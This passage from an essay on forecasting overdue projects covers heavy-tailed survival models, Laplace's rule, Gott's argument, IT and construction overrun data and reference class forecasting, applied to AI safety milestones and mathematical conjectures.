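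The result also holds for some projects that are getting closer to completion. Ord lets the hazard rate grow as a power of time, with only its scale unknown, and still finds a heavy tail. For example, if the rate rises in proportion to the time spent, the survival function eventually falls as 1/t², and the median remaining time settles at about 41% of the elapsed time. The team's actual chance of finishing rises each year, but observers also learn that its progress is slower than they had thought, and the second effect is larger. The Lindy effect disappears if the rate grows exponentially.

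A random walk that ends when it reaches a barrier can also produce a heavy tail, an idea Ord credits to the writer Nassim Taleb. In a research project, the walk could be the amount of work left. If new obstacles add work as fast as the team removes it, the median remaining time tends towards three times the time already spent. If the work left shrinks on average, however slowly, the extreme tail becomes exponential.

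The effect lasts only if the possible rates extend down to zero, because a minimum rate above zero limits it. The table uses the same range as before, then removes rates below 0.1 per year.

| Years elapsed | Median remaining time, rate from 0 to 1 | Median remaining time, rate from 0.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1 years | 2.4 years |
| 8 | 8 years | 3.4 years |
| 20 | 20 years | 4.8 years |

With the floor, the median remaining time can never exceed 6.9 years, the median wait at a rate of 0.1 per year. A forecaster would need a good reason to be sure of this floor, such as a slow fallback method that is known to work and has secure funding. For a research problem with no known route, the rate could be close to zero. It is exactly zero if the result is impossible or everyone has stopped trying.

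A uniform range is a crude way to describe uncertainty about a rate. Forecasters often use a gamma distribution instead, which has two settings, a and b. Before any waiting, the probability density of a rate k is proportional to k^(a−1) e^(−bk), and the average rate is a/b. Waiting for a time t multiplies this density by e^(−kt), which just replaces b with b + t. Averaging over the possible rates then gives the chance of staying unfinished for a further time d:

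((b + t) / (b + t + d))^a

After t years of waiting, the median remaining time is (b + t)(2^(1/a) − 1), so it grows by the same amount each year. The parameter a measures how sure the forecaster is about the rate. In each row below, b is chosen so that the initial median is four years.

| a | b, in years | Median remaining time at year 4 | Median remaining time at year 8 | Increase per year of waiting |
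|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 years | 12 years | 1 year |
| 2 | 9.7 | 5.7 years | 7.3 years | 0.41 years |
| 10 | 55.7 | 4.3 years | 4.6 years | 0.07 years |

When a is 10, the forecaster already has a firm idea of the rate, perhaps from many similar projects, and one more project's delay barely changes it. The estimates are therefore nearly the same as with a constant, known rate.

### Laplace's rule and the choice of time unit

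When a forecaster knows only how long people have been trying, the traditional tool is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each attempt as a trial with an unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every chance from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(n + 2), and the next m trials all fail with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

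Calendar time does not come in trials, so the forecaster has to decide how long a trial is. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One counts the decade as a single trial and finds a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too. The other counts ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They have the same data, but before looking at it, the first gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2 and the second gave it 1/11.

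To see where the time unit comes in, let each trial last h years. After T years of failure, the chance of a further d years of failure is

(T + h) / (T + h + d)

This is the gamma formula with a = 1 and b = h. The length of a trial therefore acts as an assumption about how quickly success usually comes. Letting h shrink to zero removes the arbitrary unit and leaves the time-invariant rule:

1 / (1 + d/T)

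The median remaining time now equals the elapsed time T, whatever unit time is measured in, as in the Pareto distribution with exponent 1. A problem that has been open for ten years has an even chance of staying open for ten more.

Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule is a weak substitute for real knowledge. It behaves as if there had already been one "virtual success", which makes very low rates unlikely from the start. This matters little after a long period of observation, but it can make forecasts far too optimistic for a new problem that experts expect to take a long time to solve. One month after somebody poses a problem, for example, the rule gives a 92% chance of a solution within the next year.

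OpenAI's four-year alignment goal shows how much this can matter. In early December 2026, 41 months had passed since the announcement and seven remained. If the clock starts at the announcement, the rule gives a 7/48 chance of success by the deadline, or 15%. If it starts ten years earlier, to include previous research, the chance is 4%. Metaculus forecasters, who knew something about the subject, gave an announced solution a 1% chance. Even allowing for the possibility that OpenAI would keep a solution quiet, they were clearly much more pessimistic than the rule implies.

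A better approach is to choose b from background knowledge, as *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* does for AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives a new problem of some type a 1% chance of being solved in its first year. With a = 1, this means b is 99 years. After ten years without a solution, the median remaining time is 109 years, compared with ten under the time-invariant rule. The elapsed time hardly changes the forecast because the forecaster already expected the problem to remain unsolved for those ten years.

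### Gott's argument

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula differently. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so it had a 50% chance of falling in the middle half of the Wall's life. If it did, the Wall would last between one-third and three times its current age again, or another 2⅔ to 24 years. The Wall came down 20 years later. By the same argument, anything has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has.

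Caves accepts the first part of this but rejects the prediction. Someone who comes across something in progress without knowing its age can reasonably treat that moment as a random point in its life. They are also more likely to come across things that last longer, because those are around for more time. Once they learn the age, the two effects cancel. Something that lasts twice as long is twice as likely to be found in progress but, once found, half as likely to be at that particular age. The probability of it lasting at least d longer is therefore S(t + d)/S(t), the ordinary update, and the random timing of the encounter doesn't affect it.

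Gott's rule predicts well for a known age only if the survival function falls as 1/t. Caves shows that this is the right assumption for someone who cannot identify any time scale, past or future, for the thing in question. The assumption is plainly wrong for people, since it gives a woman on her 50th birthday a one-in-three chance of living beyond 150.

In 1999 Caves offered Gott a bet on six dogs from a sample of 24, all six more than ten years old. Caves would pay $2,000 for each dog that lived to twice its current age and collect $1,000 for each that didn't. Gott declined, replying that the rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the whole sample. Caves later reported in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that all six had died before reaching twice their 1999 ages, so he would have won every bet.

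Gott's own tests used cases that were in progress on a certain date, whatever their age, which is the kind of sample where the rule should work. Ord reports that of 44 Broadway plays running on the day Gott's 1993 paper appeared, 42 had closed by 2016, all within Gott's 95% range. In *Space Longevity*, Gott found a success rate of 94.55% for the 313 world leaders in power on the same day, with one case undecided. The range for the remaining time is also very wide, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. For a milestone that has been open for eight years, it runs from about eleven weeks to 312 years.

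Most projects have recognizable time scales, such as a budget cycle or the time researchers usually stay in a job. Caves suggests a compromise that includes such a scale but still treats past survival as evidence of future survival, and applies it to the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. Gott's rule gives a 50% chance of another 123 years. A constant hazard rate of one in 60 per year, based on a human lifetime, gives 13%. In the compromise, the hazard rate falls with age, but more slowly than in Gott's rule, and the chance is 31%.

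By 2008 the Chicago Cubs had gone 99 years without winning the World Series, so Gott's rule gave an even chance that they would wait at least 99 more. Caves objected that players, managers and owners turn over much faster. If all 30 teams are equally likely to win each year, the median wait is about 20 years. The Cubs won in 2016, though one result can't show which estimate was better. Some team has to win nearly every year, which gives each team's hazard rate something like a floor. Nothing similar guarantees that somebody will solve a research problem.

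### Repeated forecasts of the same event

Critics of Lindy forecasts also object that repeating them can produce large errors just before the event, when an accurate warning would be most useful. Suppose a problem will be solved after exactly ten years, and each year a forecaster predicts that the remaining time will equal the time elapsed. At year two the forecast is two more years, but the solution is eight years away. At year five the forecast is exactly right. At year nine it is nine more years, but the solution is only one year away.

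The arithmetic is correct, but it uses the date of the solution, which nobody knew at year nine. A fair test should include all the problems that reach that age. Suppose 1,000 problems have a survival function of 1/t from the first year onwards. About 111 are still open at year nine. Eleven are solved in the following year, and about 56 are still open at year 18. The forecast of nine more years is very wrong for the eleven, but it is the correct median for all 111, and without other evidence no forecaster could tell in advance which eleven would be solved so soon.

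The steady drift towards later dates is not a bias either. In the same example, a problem that is open at year eight has a 50% chance of a solution by year 16. Over the next year there is a 1/9 chance that someone solves it, and otherwise the forecast drops to 44%. Averaging the two outcomes gives

1/9 × 100% + 8/9 × 44% = 50%

The small drop in most cases exactly balances the large jump in a few, so the forecaster has no reason to change the forecast in advance.

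This defence works only if the durations have such a heavy tail. Ord proves that predicting "as long again" is too high half the time and too low half the time for any distribution, provided that someone makes the prediction throughout the life of every case. This guarantee is weak because it covers predictions across all ages, not the prediction for one old project. If every project took exactly ten years, the predictions would be too low for the first five years and too high for the last five, with an average error of five years, while anyone who had noticed the pattern would make no errors.

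The critics are also right that a median is a poor basis for deciding when to act. At year nine, the same forecast that gives a median of nine more years also gives a 10% chance of a solution in the next twelve months. Someone who would be badly hurt by an early solution should plan around that 10%.

### How people make these predictions

Griffiths and Tenenbaum tested whether people adjust their predictions to the shape of the distribution. They surveyed two groups of undergraduates, one of 208 and one of 142. For each of five topics, each student saw one elapsed amount, such as a man's age or the time a cake had spent in the oven, and predicted the total. The researchers compared the median answers with the best predictions from real data.

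The best prediction rule depends on the shape of the distribution. For a bell curve, the prediction should stay near the average until the elapsed time gets close to it, and then move just ahead of the elapsed time. For a power law, a family of heavy-tailed distributions that includes the Pareto, the prediction should be a fixed multiple of the amount so far. For film takings, which are an example, the multiple is about 1.5, so a film that has earned $6 million should end at about $9 million and one that has earned $40 million at about $60 million. For terms in the US House of Representatives, which have an exponential tail, the rule is to add a constant number of years to the time already served. The students' answers followed the appropriate rule for film takings, House terms, poems, life spans and film run times.

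The students did worse on the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs. Their answers had the right form but were too high. Another 35 students, asked for the length of a typical reign, gave a median answer of 30 years, roughly double what the historical data imply. Forecasters of AI safety milestones are probably in a similar position. They might recognize by analogy with other research that a problem is heavy-tailed, and still be wrong about the scale by a factor of two or more.

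Researchers dispute how much any one student knew. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, simulated people who could each remember only two examples. Each simulated person discarded any example smaller than the amount so far and answered with the smallest one left, or added 30% to the amount so far if none was left. The median of their answers fitted the real students' answers better than the original model did in six of eight topics, which suggests that the accuracy may have come from averaging over more than a hundred people. *The wisdom of individuals* (2009) reports a later experiment that examined individuals' knowledge more closely and contradicted the two-example model. Combining several people's forecasts is sensible either way, but it matters more if the two-example model is right.

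Griffiths and Tenenbaum's model predicts less remaining time for an overdue project than the update in this section does. They assumed that the questioner picks a case and then a random moment within it, which favours short durations. Someone who follows a milestone from its announcement has not sampled a moment at random. For the power law that best matched the answers about waiting on hold, their rule adds 33% to the time so far, whereas dividing the survival function by its current value adds 62%.

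*Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* presents evidence that, in several everyday settings, people's estimates of the remaining delay grow as they wait. For someone with such beliefs, the rational plan is to wait for a limited time and then give up. The owner of an overdue milestone may reason the same way, and the growing forecast then makes it more likely that the milestone is never reached.

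### The case for thin tails

Most project plans assume thin tails, which is reasonable when a project consists of many known steps with independent durations, because overruns and early finishes partly cancel. The average total duration grows in proportion to the number of steps, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

Suppose a project has 16 sequential steps, each taking three months on average with a standard deviation of three months. The total averages 48 months with a standard deviation of 3 × √16, or 12 months, which are the figures used for the normal distribution in the comparison above. The normal distribution is only an approximation here. If each step's duration has an exponential distribution, the chance that the project is still unfinished at year eight is about 1 in 1,500, and the median remaining time is then 0.3 years. That is longer than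 the 0.16 years under the normal distribution, but in both cases it is reasonable to expect completion soon.

*Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis* sets out the assumptions this argument requires. Planning methods like PERT, which divide a project into activities and combine estimates of their durations, assume that the planner knows every activity in advance and that the duration of one does not affect the others.

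The steps' durations may not be independent, because a shortage of computing power or the loss of a key researcher can slow every step at once. If the durations of every pair of steps have a correlation of only 0.2, the standard deviation of the 16-step project's total duration doubles to two years.

Steps that run in parallel cause a different problem. The abstract *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis* states that the PERT approximations then in use led to optimistic completion dates. This can happen when planners look only at the chain of steps they expect to take longest. If a project needs three independent chains, each with a four-year average and a one-year standard deviation, the chance that all three finish by year four is 1 in 8, and the average completion time is about 4.8 years.

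The most serious violation is a step missing from the plan, because averaging over the known steps cannot account for it. A forecaster can allow for this by giving some probability to a heavy-tailed alternative. In the table, the forecaster starts with 99% on the normal distribution and 1% on the Pareto, both with a median of four years.

| Years elapsed | Probability that the Pareto is right | Median remaining time |
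|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 0.68 years |
| 5 | 2% | 0.42 years |
| 6 | 13% | 0.33 years |
| 7 | 68% | 2.5 years |
| 8 | 99% | 7.8 years |

For two years after the expected date, the forecaster is right to treat the project as nearly done, and the median remaining time keeps shrinking. Over the next two years, the median grows more than twentyfold, with no news except the continued delay. Giving the heavy-tailed alternative an initial probability of 0.1% instead of 1% postpones this change by only a few months. The probability of that alternative rises from 17% at year seven to 89% at year eight. So having some initial doubt matters more than its exact size, and the long-run forecast depends mainly on how far projects overrun once their plans have failed.

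## How late software and infrastructure projects finish

Researchers have recorded planned and actual results for thousands of information technology (IT) and construction projects. These records are the closest large body of evidence for safety milestones that consist of engineering work with a known method. The best-known results show very heavy tails, but for cost overruns. There is less evidence on schedule overruns, and it suggests a milder tail.

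### Cost overruns

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected data on 5,392 IT projects that companies and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. They were able to calculate the ratio of actual to estimated cost for 4,677 of them. The median ratio was 1.0, so the typical project came in on budget, but the average was 1.8. The most extreme case was a workflow project budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

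The researchers fitted a power law to the 495 projects that cost more than twice their estimate. The share of these projects that cost more than x times their estimate falls roughly as (2/x)^1.3. The paper gives the exponent as 2.3 because it describes the probability density, which falls one power faster than the survival function. Other studies use the survival exponent, so comparing them with this paper requires subtracting 1 from its figure. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. With an exponent of 1.3, about 5% of the projects that cost more than twice their estimate reach twenty times it. Statistical tests rejected a lognormal distribution for these costs but not the power law.

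A later paper from the same research group, *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), compares 23 types of project. IT is the only type with a survival exponent of 1 or less, so its fitted distribution has no finite average. In practice, larger samples keep turning up overruns big enough to raise the average again. *When IT Projects Go Wild*, Percival's summary of the paper, gives the IT exponent as 0.92, based on 5,360 IT projects out of 11,011 projects in total. Only about 41% of the IT projects went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear power projects and every Olympic Games in the data. But 18% of the IT projects exceeded their budgets by more than half, and their average overrun was 453%.

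The other 22 types all have exponents above 1. Many of them go over budget more often than IT does, but their worst overruns are smaller relative to the estimate.

The drop from 1.3 to 0.92 is less surprising than it looks, because the exponent depends on where the tail is assumed to start. In the 2022 data, the survival exponent also fell below 1 when the researchers fitted only projects above a threshold somewhere between 7 and 19 times the estimate.

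### Why time is different from cost

Budzier and Flyvbjerg's *Overspend?* (2012) studied 1,355 public-sector IT projects, which lasted 35 months on average. The typical project had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than planned. Among the 18% with the worst cost overruns, the median project cost 130% more than planned but took only 41% longer. Similarly, in a related collection of 1,471 IT projects, the worst sixth overran their budgets by 200% on average and their schedules by almost 70%.

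These comparisons probably understate the tail for time, because they pick out the worst projects by cost. They would miss a two-person project that dragged on for years. Flyvbjerg and colleagues ran a better test by fitting the schedules directly, using the 962 projects in their 2022 sample that had the necessary data. For projects that took more than 1.08 times as long as planned, the survival exponent was 2.3. With that exponent, only about 0.5% of the projects past the threshold reach ten times that threshold, a tenth of the share for cost. The result for time is also less certain, because the test they describe for schedules failed to reject a power law, whereas for cost they also ruled out a lognormal.

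McGraw Hill's *Solving for Project Risk Management* states that schedule delays can average as much as cost growth in percentage terms, and sometimes more. Schedule delays could still have a lighter tail than cost growth, since two distributions can have the same average even if one produces far more extreme cases.

One likely reason for the difference is that extra costs always add up, but extra time doesn't if people can work in parallel. Suppose a fault creates two months of extra work in each of ten components. Ten teams could finish it in two months, while a single team would need 20, but the cost is 20 months of work either way. Managers can also spend money to meet a deadline, for example by hiring contractors.

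This explanation is untested. If it is right, a safety milestone that depends on three irreplaceable specialists could have nearly as heavy a tail for time as for cost, because they would have to do the extra work one piece at a time.

### Delays in construction

Love, Sing and colleagues analysed schedule overruns in 276 Australian construction and engineering projects in *Probability distribution fitting of schedule overruns in construction projects* (2013). The best overall fit was a four-parameter Burr distribution, whose upper tail falls as a power law, rather than a bell curve. The best fit varied with contract size. For contracts between A$1 million and A$10 million, it was a log-logistic distribution, which also has a power-law tail. For those above A$50 million, it was a beta distribution, which has a fixed maximum and therefore no heavy tail.

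These results don't rule out large projects running very late. Dividing 276 projects into five size groups leaves an average of about 55 per group, and a group that small may contain no extreme case by chance. With several flexible distribution families to choose from, the best-fitting one can also change from group to group by chance.

Much more data exists on the individual activities that make up a project, such as excavating a site or installing pipes. Vazquez, Marasinou and colleagues (2023), in *Activity delay patterns in project networks*, used 180 construction schedules with about 300,000 activities, of which 108,745 took longer than planned. The raw delays ranged from days to years and didn't follow any simple distribution. The researchers then corrected for four risk factors: the planned duration, the number of activities that had to finish first, the number waiting on the result,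 and the words in the activity's name. ("Excavation" and "piping" were among the words that signalled a high risk, and "check" signalled a low one.)

After this correction, the remaining variation was close to lognormal, and a statistical test no longer detected a difference. The spread was still large. Among delayed activities with the same risk factors, about two-thirds of delays were within a factor of 3.2 of the median. So even a planner who knows all four factors can predict the size of a delay only very roughly.

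A project's delay depends on how the delays of its activities combine. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (Vazquez 2023, published in a physics journal in 2024) derives a distribution for the whole project's delay in four steps.

1. When delays are heavy-tailed, one large delay usually outweighs all the others. The project is therefore less than z days late approximately when every activity is less than z days late.
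2. The probability of this is the product of the probabilities for the separate activities.
3. For a large number of activities, extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest value in a sample, suggests that the product has the form exp(−(z_c/z)^(1/s)). Here z_c is the typical project delay and s sets how heavy the tail is.
4. If the activity delays are lognormal, Vazquez sets s equal to 1. The chance of a delay longer than z is then close to z_c/z when z is large.

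This would be the same very heavy tail as in Gott's rule, in which the median remaining time equals the time already spent. But the fourth step is doubtful, because the tail of a lognormal distribution eventually falls faster than any power of z. The largest of N lognormal delays is at most N times as likely to exceed z as a single delay is, so its tail must also eventually fall faster than z_c/z, although the two might look similar over a limited range.

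The model also predicts delays that are far too long. For two real construction schedules, it gives a 95% chance of finishing more than 13 years late for one and more than 42 years late for the other. Vazquez and colleagues cite studies in which about 75% of construction projects finished late, with a median delay of 20% to 40% of the project's duration. The fitted values help explain the gap, since in the model a delayed activity planned for 100 days typically slips by about 800 days. This may be because the formula was fitted mostly to short activities.

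The first step is still useful because, if a project's delay comes mostly from its worst activity, a forecaster learns more by asking which single component could go badly wrong than by adding a small allowance to each one.

### How one fault can spread

The argument for thin tails assumed that delays in different steps are independent. Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose that IT projects break this assumption because their components depend on each other. A problem in one component forces changes in others, which force further changes. The researchers compare this to a forest fire, where the damage from a lightning strike depends on how many trees stand close together.

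They tested the idea on a simulated project of 300 components, each costing one unit. About half the components had no dependents, most of the others had one to five, one had 25 and one had 75. In each run, a randomly chosen component overran by between 0.1 and 280 units, with every amount equally likely. Every component that depended on it, directly or indirectly, then overran by the same amount. After 5,000 runs, the project costs had a power-law tail with a survival exponent of 1.5, close to the 1.3 in the real data.

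The simulation shows that dependencies can create a heavy tail even if the original faults don't have one. An isolated fault could at most roughly double the project's cost, while one that reached 75 other components could multiply it by more than 70. But the power law began at about 29 times the planned cost in the simulation, compared with twice the planned cost in the real data. The simulation also assumes that a fault spreads at full strength, an extreme assumption that the researchers say they made for simplicity. They did not check the mechanism against records of how faults spread in real projects.

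Some safety projects have this structure. Anthropic's planned system for monitoring its AI development has to collect records from many internal tools, store them securely and have AI models analyse them. If one tool's records turn out to be unreliable, engineers may have to change the storage, the analysis and the rules for raising an alarm. By contrast, a flaw in one of 20 separate safety tests usually doesn't affect the other 19, unless all 20 share the same grading software. A policy proposal has few technical dependencies, and its delays are more likely to come from the people who have to approve it.

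A forecaster can check for the mechanism by asking the team how many other components would need to change if a given one failed. If the team answers "most of them" for even one component, a thin-tailed forecast is hard to justify.

### Whether estimates improve as a project proceeds

Project managers often assume that their estimates become more accurate as work advances. The usual illustration is the "cone of uncertainty", a diagram in which early estimates can be wrong by a factor of four in either direction and the range narrows steadily until completion. Leanpub's *The Cone of Uncertainty* traces the diagram to a 1981 book by the software engineer Barry Boehm, who explained in a footnote that the ranges were "determined subjectively". Later writers cited the diagram as if it were based on data.

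In *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, Little (2006) used records from Landmark Graphics, a software company, to test whether uncertainty narrows as a project proceeds. The ratio of actual to estimated duration was lognormal, and the range of uncertainty stayed nearly the same throughout a project. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the 106 projects in Little's study took on average twice as long as estimated, and the worst took almost seven times as long.

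The Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021) examines a Landmark dataset of 121 completed projects and 882 estimates, and explains why a cone can appear even if managers learn nothing. A new estimate of the total duration can't be shorter than the time already spent, and this limit sets the top edge of the cone. The actual total can be at most twice an estimate made halfway through the project, and at most 1.25 times an estimate made when the project is 80% complete.

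Suppose a project will take 24 months and its manager always estimates that the remaining work will take half as long as it really will. At the start, the manager estimates 12 months in total, and the actual duration is twice that. At month 12, the manager estimates six more months, or 18 in total, and the actual duration is 1.33 times that. At month 18, the estimate is three more months, or 21 in total, and the ratio is down to 1.14. The estimates of total duration have improved, but the manager still underestimates the remaining time by a factor of two.

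If Little's result applies, a team that has been too optimistic from the start probably still is, so its estimate of the remaining time needs about the same proportional correction as its original plan. At Landmark's average, "three more months" would mean about six months.

This evidence comes from one company, and the estimates came from managers' status reports. The managers may have privately expected something else, since an honest revision can make a manager look bad. Steve McConnell, who popularized the cone, responded to Little's article by insisting that the cone represented a best case. He may be right, but a forecaster who sees only the published dates can't tell whether a particular team achieves it.

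### Reference class forecasting

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take because they are optimistic when they plan. This is the planning fallacy. A planner typically imagines the steps of the project going roughly as intended, and gives too little weight to the many ways in which something could go wrong. Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to look at how long similar tasks took in the past. Flyvbjerg and others developed this into a method called reference class forecasting:

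1. Collect similar past projects, including unfinished and cancelled ones, and find the first planned duration of each.
2. Divide each actual duration by the planned one.
3. Arrange the ratios into a distribution.
4. Multiply the new project's estimate by that distribution.
5. Adjust the result only if there is specific evidence that the new project differs from the others.

Suppose a laboratory estimates that it will take 24 months to build a monitoring system. The 2022 study provides an exponent for schedules, 2.3, but a forecaster also needs to know how many projects pass the threshold of 1.08. One way to fill this gap is to treat the 24% overrun of the typical project in Budzier and Flyvbjerg as the median. The probability that a project takes more than r times its estimate is then

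S(r) = ½ × (1.24 / r)^2.3, for r above 1.08

| Months since the start | Multiple of the estimate | Probability still unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 1.08 | 68% |
| 36 | 1.5 | 32% |
| 48 | 2 | 17% |
| 60 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 96 | 4 | 3% |

The median completion date moves from month 24 to month 30, a fairly small correction that simply adding 24% to the estimate would also give. The range changes more. The work has a 20% chance of taking more than 44 months and a 10% chance of taking more than five years.

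Choosing another reference class changes the result. A lognormal distribution with a median ratio of 1.67 and a standard deviation of 0.6 on the log scale roughly reproduces the average and the worst case of Little's 106 projects. The median forecast is then 40 months instead of 30, with a 10% chance of taking more than seven years. Reporting both forecasts would be more honest than choosing one, unless the forecaster has good reason to think the laboratory resembles one of the two samples.

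The method assumes that delays grow in proportion to planned duration. Activity data from Vazquez and colleagues supports this: activities planned to take twice as long had delays about twice as long. Vazquez argues that nobody has justified the assumption for whole projects, and proposes a scale based on the number of activities and the duration of the longest one. He tested this scale on delays that his own model produced, so planned duration remains the simpler choice until someone tests both on recorded delays.

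The first step is the hardest for AI safety, because teams often believe that nothing like their project has been done before. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniqueness Trap*, studied more than 1,300 IT projects and found no correlation between how unusual a project was and how unusual its managers thought it was. Projects whose managers saw them as unique also performed worse. The warning applies to safety teams, though some of their work really is new.

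A loosely related reference class can still set a lower limit for a forecast. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a Swedish official who wanted to estimate the cost of decommissioning nuclear plants. Flyvbjerg at first thought there was nothing to compare it with, but the official proposed using the cost risk of roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a floor, assuming that decommissioning would be worse, and revising the figure later. A forecaster could likewise use IT schedules as a floor for a safety system with new technical problems.

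The first phase of Anthropic's secure research environment took 4.2 times as long as planned. Under the distribution in the table, about 3% of projects take at least 4.2 times as long as estimated. Anthropic has completed six of its roadmap goals, and the chance that at least one of six would run that late is about 17%, so this case is not enough to reject the distribution.

### The dispute over the overrun data

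Other researchers have attacked the evidence behind this method. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) criticized a 2002 paper by Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl that attributed cost underestimates in transport projects to optimism or deliberate misrepresentation. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui called this a false dichotomy that ignores how large infrastructure projects come about.

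Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also objected to the data. The 2002 paper measured overruns against the budget when the decision to build was made. They preferred the later budget, set when the contract was signed, which usually gives a smaller overrun. They said the sample of 258 projects was not representative and should have contained 383.

Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract budget works for judging a contractor, but they wanted to know whether governments had accurate information when they decided to build, and a budget written afterwards cannot show that. They agreed that the sample was not representative and noted that the original paper had said so. They thought the true overruns were probably worse, because organizations that keep good records and share them are likely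 to manage their projects better.

Flyvbjerg's side has the better argument about the baseline. Forecasters should measure delays from the same stage at which they are making the new estimate. For a published safety goal, that usually means measuring from the first announced date.

The argument about the sample is less settled. Flyvbjerg and his coauthors are right that the required sample size hardly depends on the size of a large population. They also argued that any sample is large enough once the results are statistically significant, but significance doesn't correct for biased selection, and neither does a larger sample chosen in the same way. They give plausible reasons for thinking that the bias makes overruns look smaller, but they haven't measured it.

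Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argued in a rejoinder, *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, that the evidence for the planning fallacy rested on "methodological artifacts". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019) replied in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era* that they had listed 14 statistical errors in the first critique and the critics had defended none of them. They said the critics had silently corrected one, a recommendation to measure uncertainty by the standard deviation, which is a poor guide when the distribution is skewed and fat-tailed. They also rejected a study of 161 projects that the critics had used, because it relied on supervisors' memories of how well projects had gone. Four of the seven answers on the study's rating scale counted as success, so even random answers would have made most projects look successful.

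A forecaster can use a distribution of past delays without knowing whether optimism, dishonesty or changes to the project caused them. The cause matters when the forecaster applies the data to a different kind of organization. If most of the delay in public projects came from officials who understated the schedule to win funding, a laboratory with no such incentive should expect less delay. The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Peter Love, the lead author of both critiques, had earlier led the 2013 study that rejected a bell curve for Australian schedule overruns.

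### Cancelled projects

Flyvbjerg and colleagues included only completed projects because organizations tend not to track the final results of terminated ones. The Landmark dataset that The Shape of Code examined also contains only completed projects.

Budzier and Flyvbjerg describe a case that a dataset of completed projects would miss. In May 1996 a British government agency and the Post Office awarded a seven-year contract worth £1 billion to change how 17 million people received their benefits. By the end of that year, they had extended software development from seven months to twelve. They abandoned the project in May 1999, with the software unfinished and the project forecast to finish three years late.

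The effect on a forecast can be large. If one in ten projects like the 24-month monitoring system never finishes but stays officially open, then out of 100 such projects, 90 follow the distribution in the table. About 15 of those 90 are still unfinished at month 48, and the ten that will never finish bring the total to 25. A project still open at month 48 therefore has a 40% chance of never finishing, up from 10% at the start. Its median remaining time is about 57 months, compared with 17 months if the ten are excluded.

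This is close to the worst case, because owners cancel many failing projects openly. If they had announced all ten cancellations before month 48, the 15 remaining projects would have a median of 17 months to go. So the forecast depends heavily on whether an organization announces its cancellations.

Cutting a project's scope can also hide a delay. Budzier and Flyvbjerg report that half of public-sector IT projects had their budgets cut in the previous four years, by an average of 75%. A project that loses most of its budget and still finishes on time has probably delivered less than its owner first promised. Under the standards for recording milestones, it should count as redefined.

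### The shape for an engineering deliverable

The schedule data gives little support for a bell curve or for the cost exponents, and using those exponents would make overdue projects look much worse than they are. Under a power law, the median remaining time is a fixed fraction of the time already spent, and the fraction depends only on the exponent. The table applies four distributions to the same 24-month project after it has run late.

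| Distribution | Median remaining time at month 36 | At month 48 | At month 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule power law, exponent 2.3 | 13 months | 17 months | 25 months |
| Lognormal, based on Little's projects | 20 months | 20 months | 20 months |
| Cost power law from 2022, exponent 1.3 | 25 months | 34 months | 51 months |
| Cost power law from 2025, exponent 0.92 | 40 months | 54 months | 81 months |

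The first two rows use evidence about time. In the first, the median remaining time grows by about four months for each year of waiting. In the second, it hardly changes over three years, much as it would with a constant hazard rate. The last two rows show the error from mistaking cost exponents for schedule exponents, which is at least a factor of two by month 72.

A lognormal distribution, or a power law with an exponent of about 2.3, is a reasonable starting point for an engineering deliverable that people already know how to build. Under either one, once the work is clearly overdue, the expected remaining wait is unlikely to shrink much just because time has passed, and it may grow slowly. A thinner tail is justified if the remaining steps are few, familiar and independent, and someone can check that the earlier ones are complete. A heavier tail is justified if components depend closely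 on each other, if a few people have to do all the repairs, or if the owner might abandon the work without saying so.

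## How long research problems stay open, and how to count research effort

Engineering deliverables have planned durations that forecasters can compare with results, but a research problem with no known route to a solution has no credible plan. The best substitute is a record of how long similar problems stayed open. Mathematics has unusually good records because mathematicians usually know when a problem was posed and can agree on whether it has been solved.

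### Conjectures before AI

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but haven't proved. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports a survival analysis that the research group AI Impacts did on conjectures. In 2014 the group listed conjectures from Wikipedia, with the date each was posed and the date it was settled, if it had been. It updated the list in 2020 and used the Kaplan-Meier method, treating conjectures that were still open as censored cases.

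An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which Bergal rounds to "about 100 years", fitted the survival function closely. The fit leaves out the last point, at 750 years, where the survival function reached zero and the spreadsheet could not take its logarithm.

A half-life of 117 years means a hazard rate of about 0.6% per year. Because an exponential distribution is memoryless, a conjecture's age was little help in predicting how much longer it would stay open. A notable conjecture had about a 6% chance of being solved in the next decade, whether it was 10 or 300 years old. The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, which uses only age, gives 50% for the 10-year-old conjecture and 3% for the 300-year-old one.

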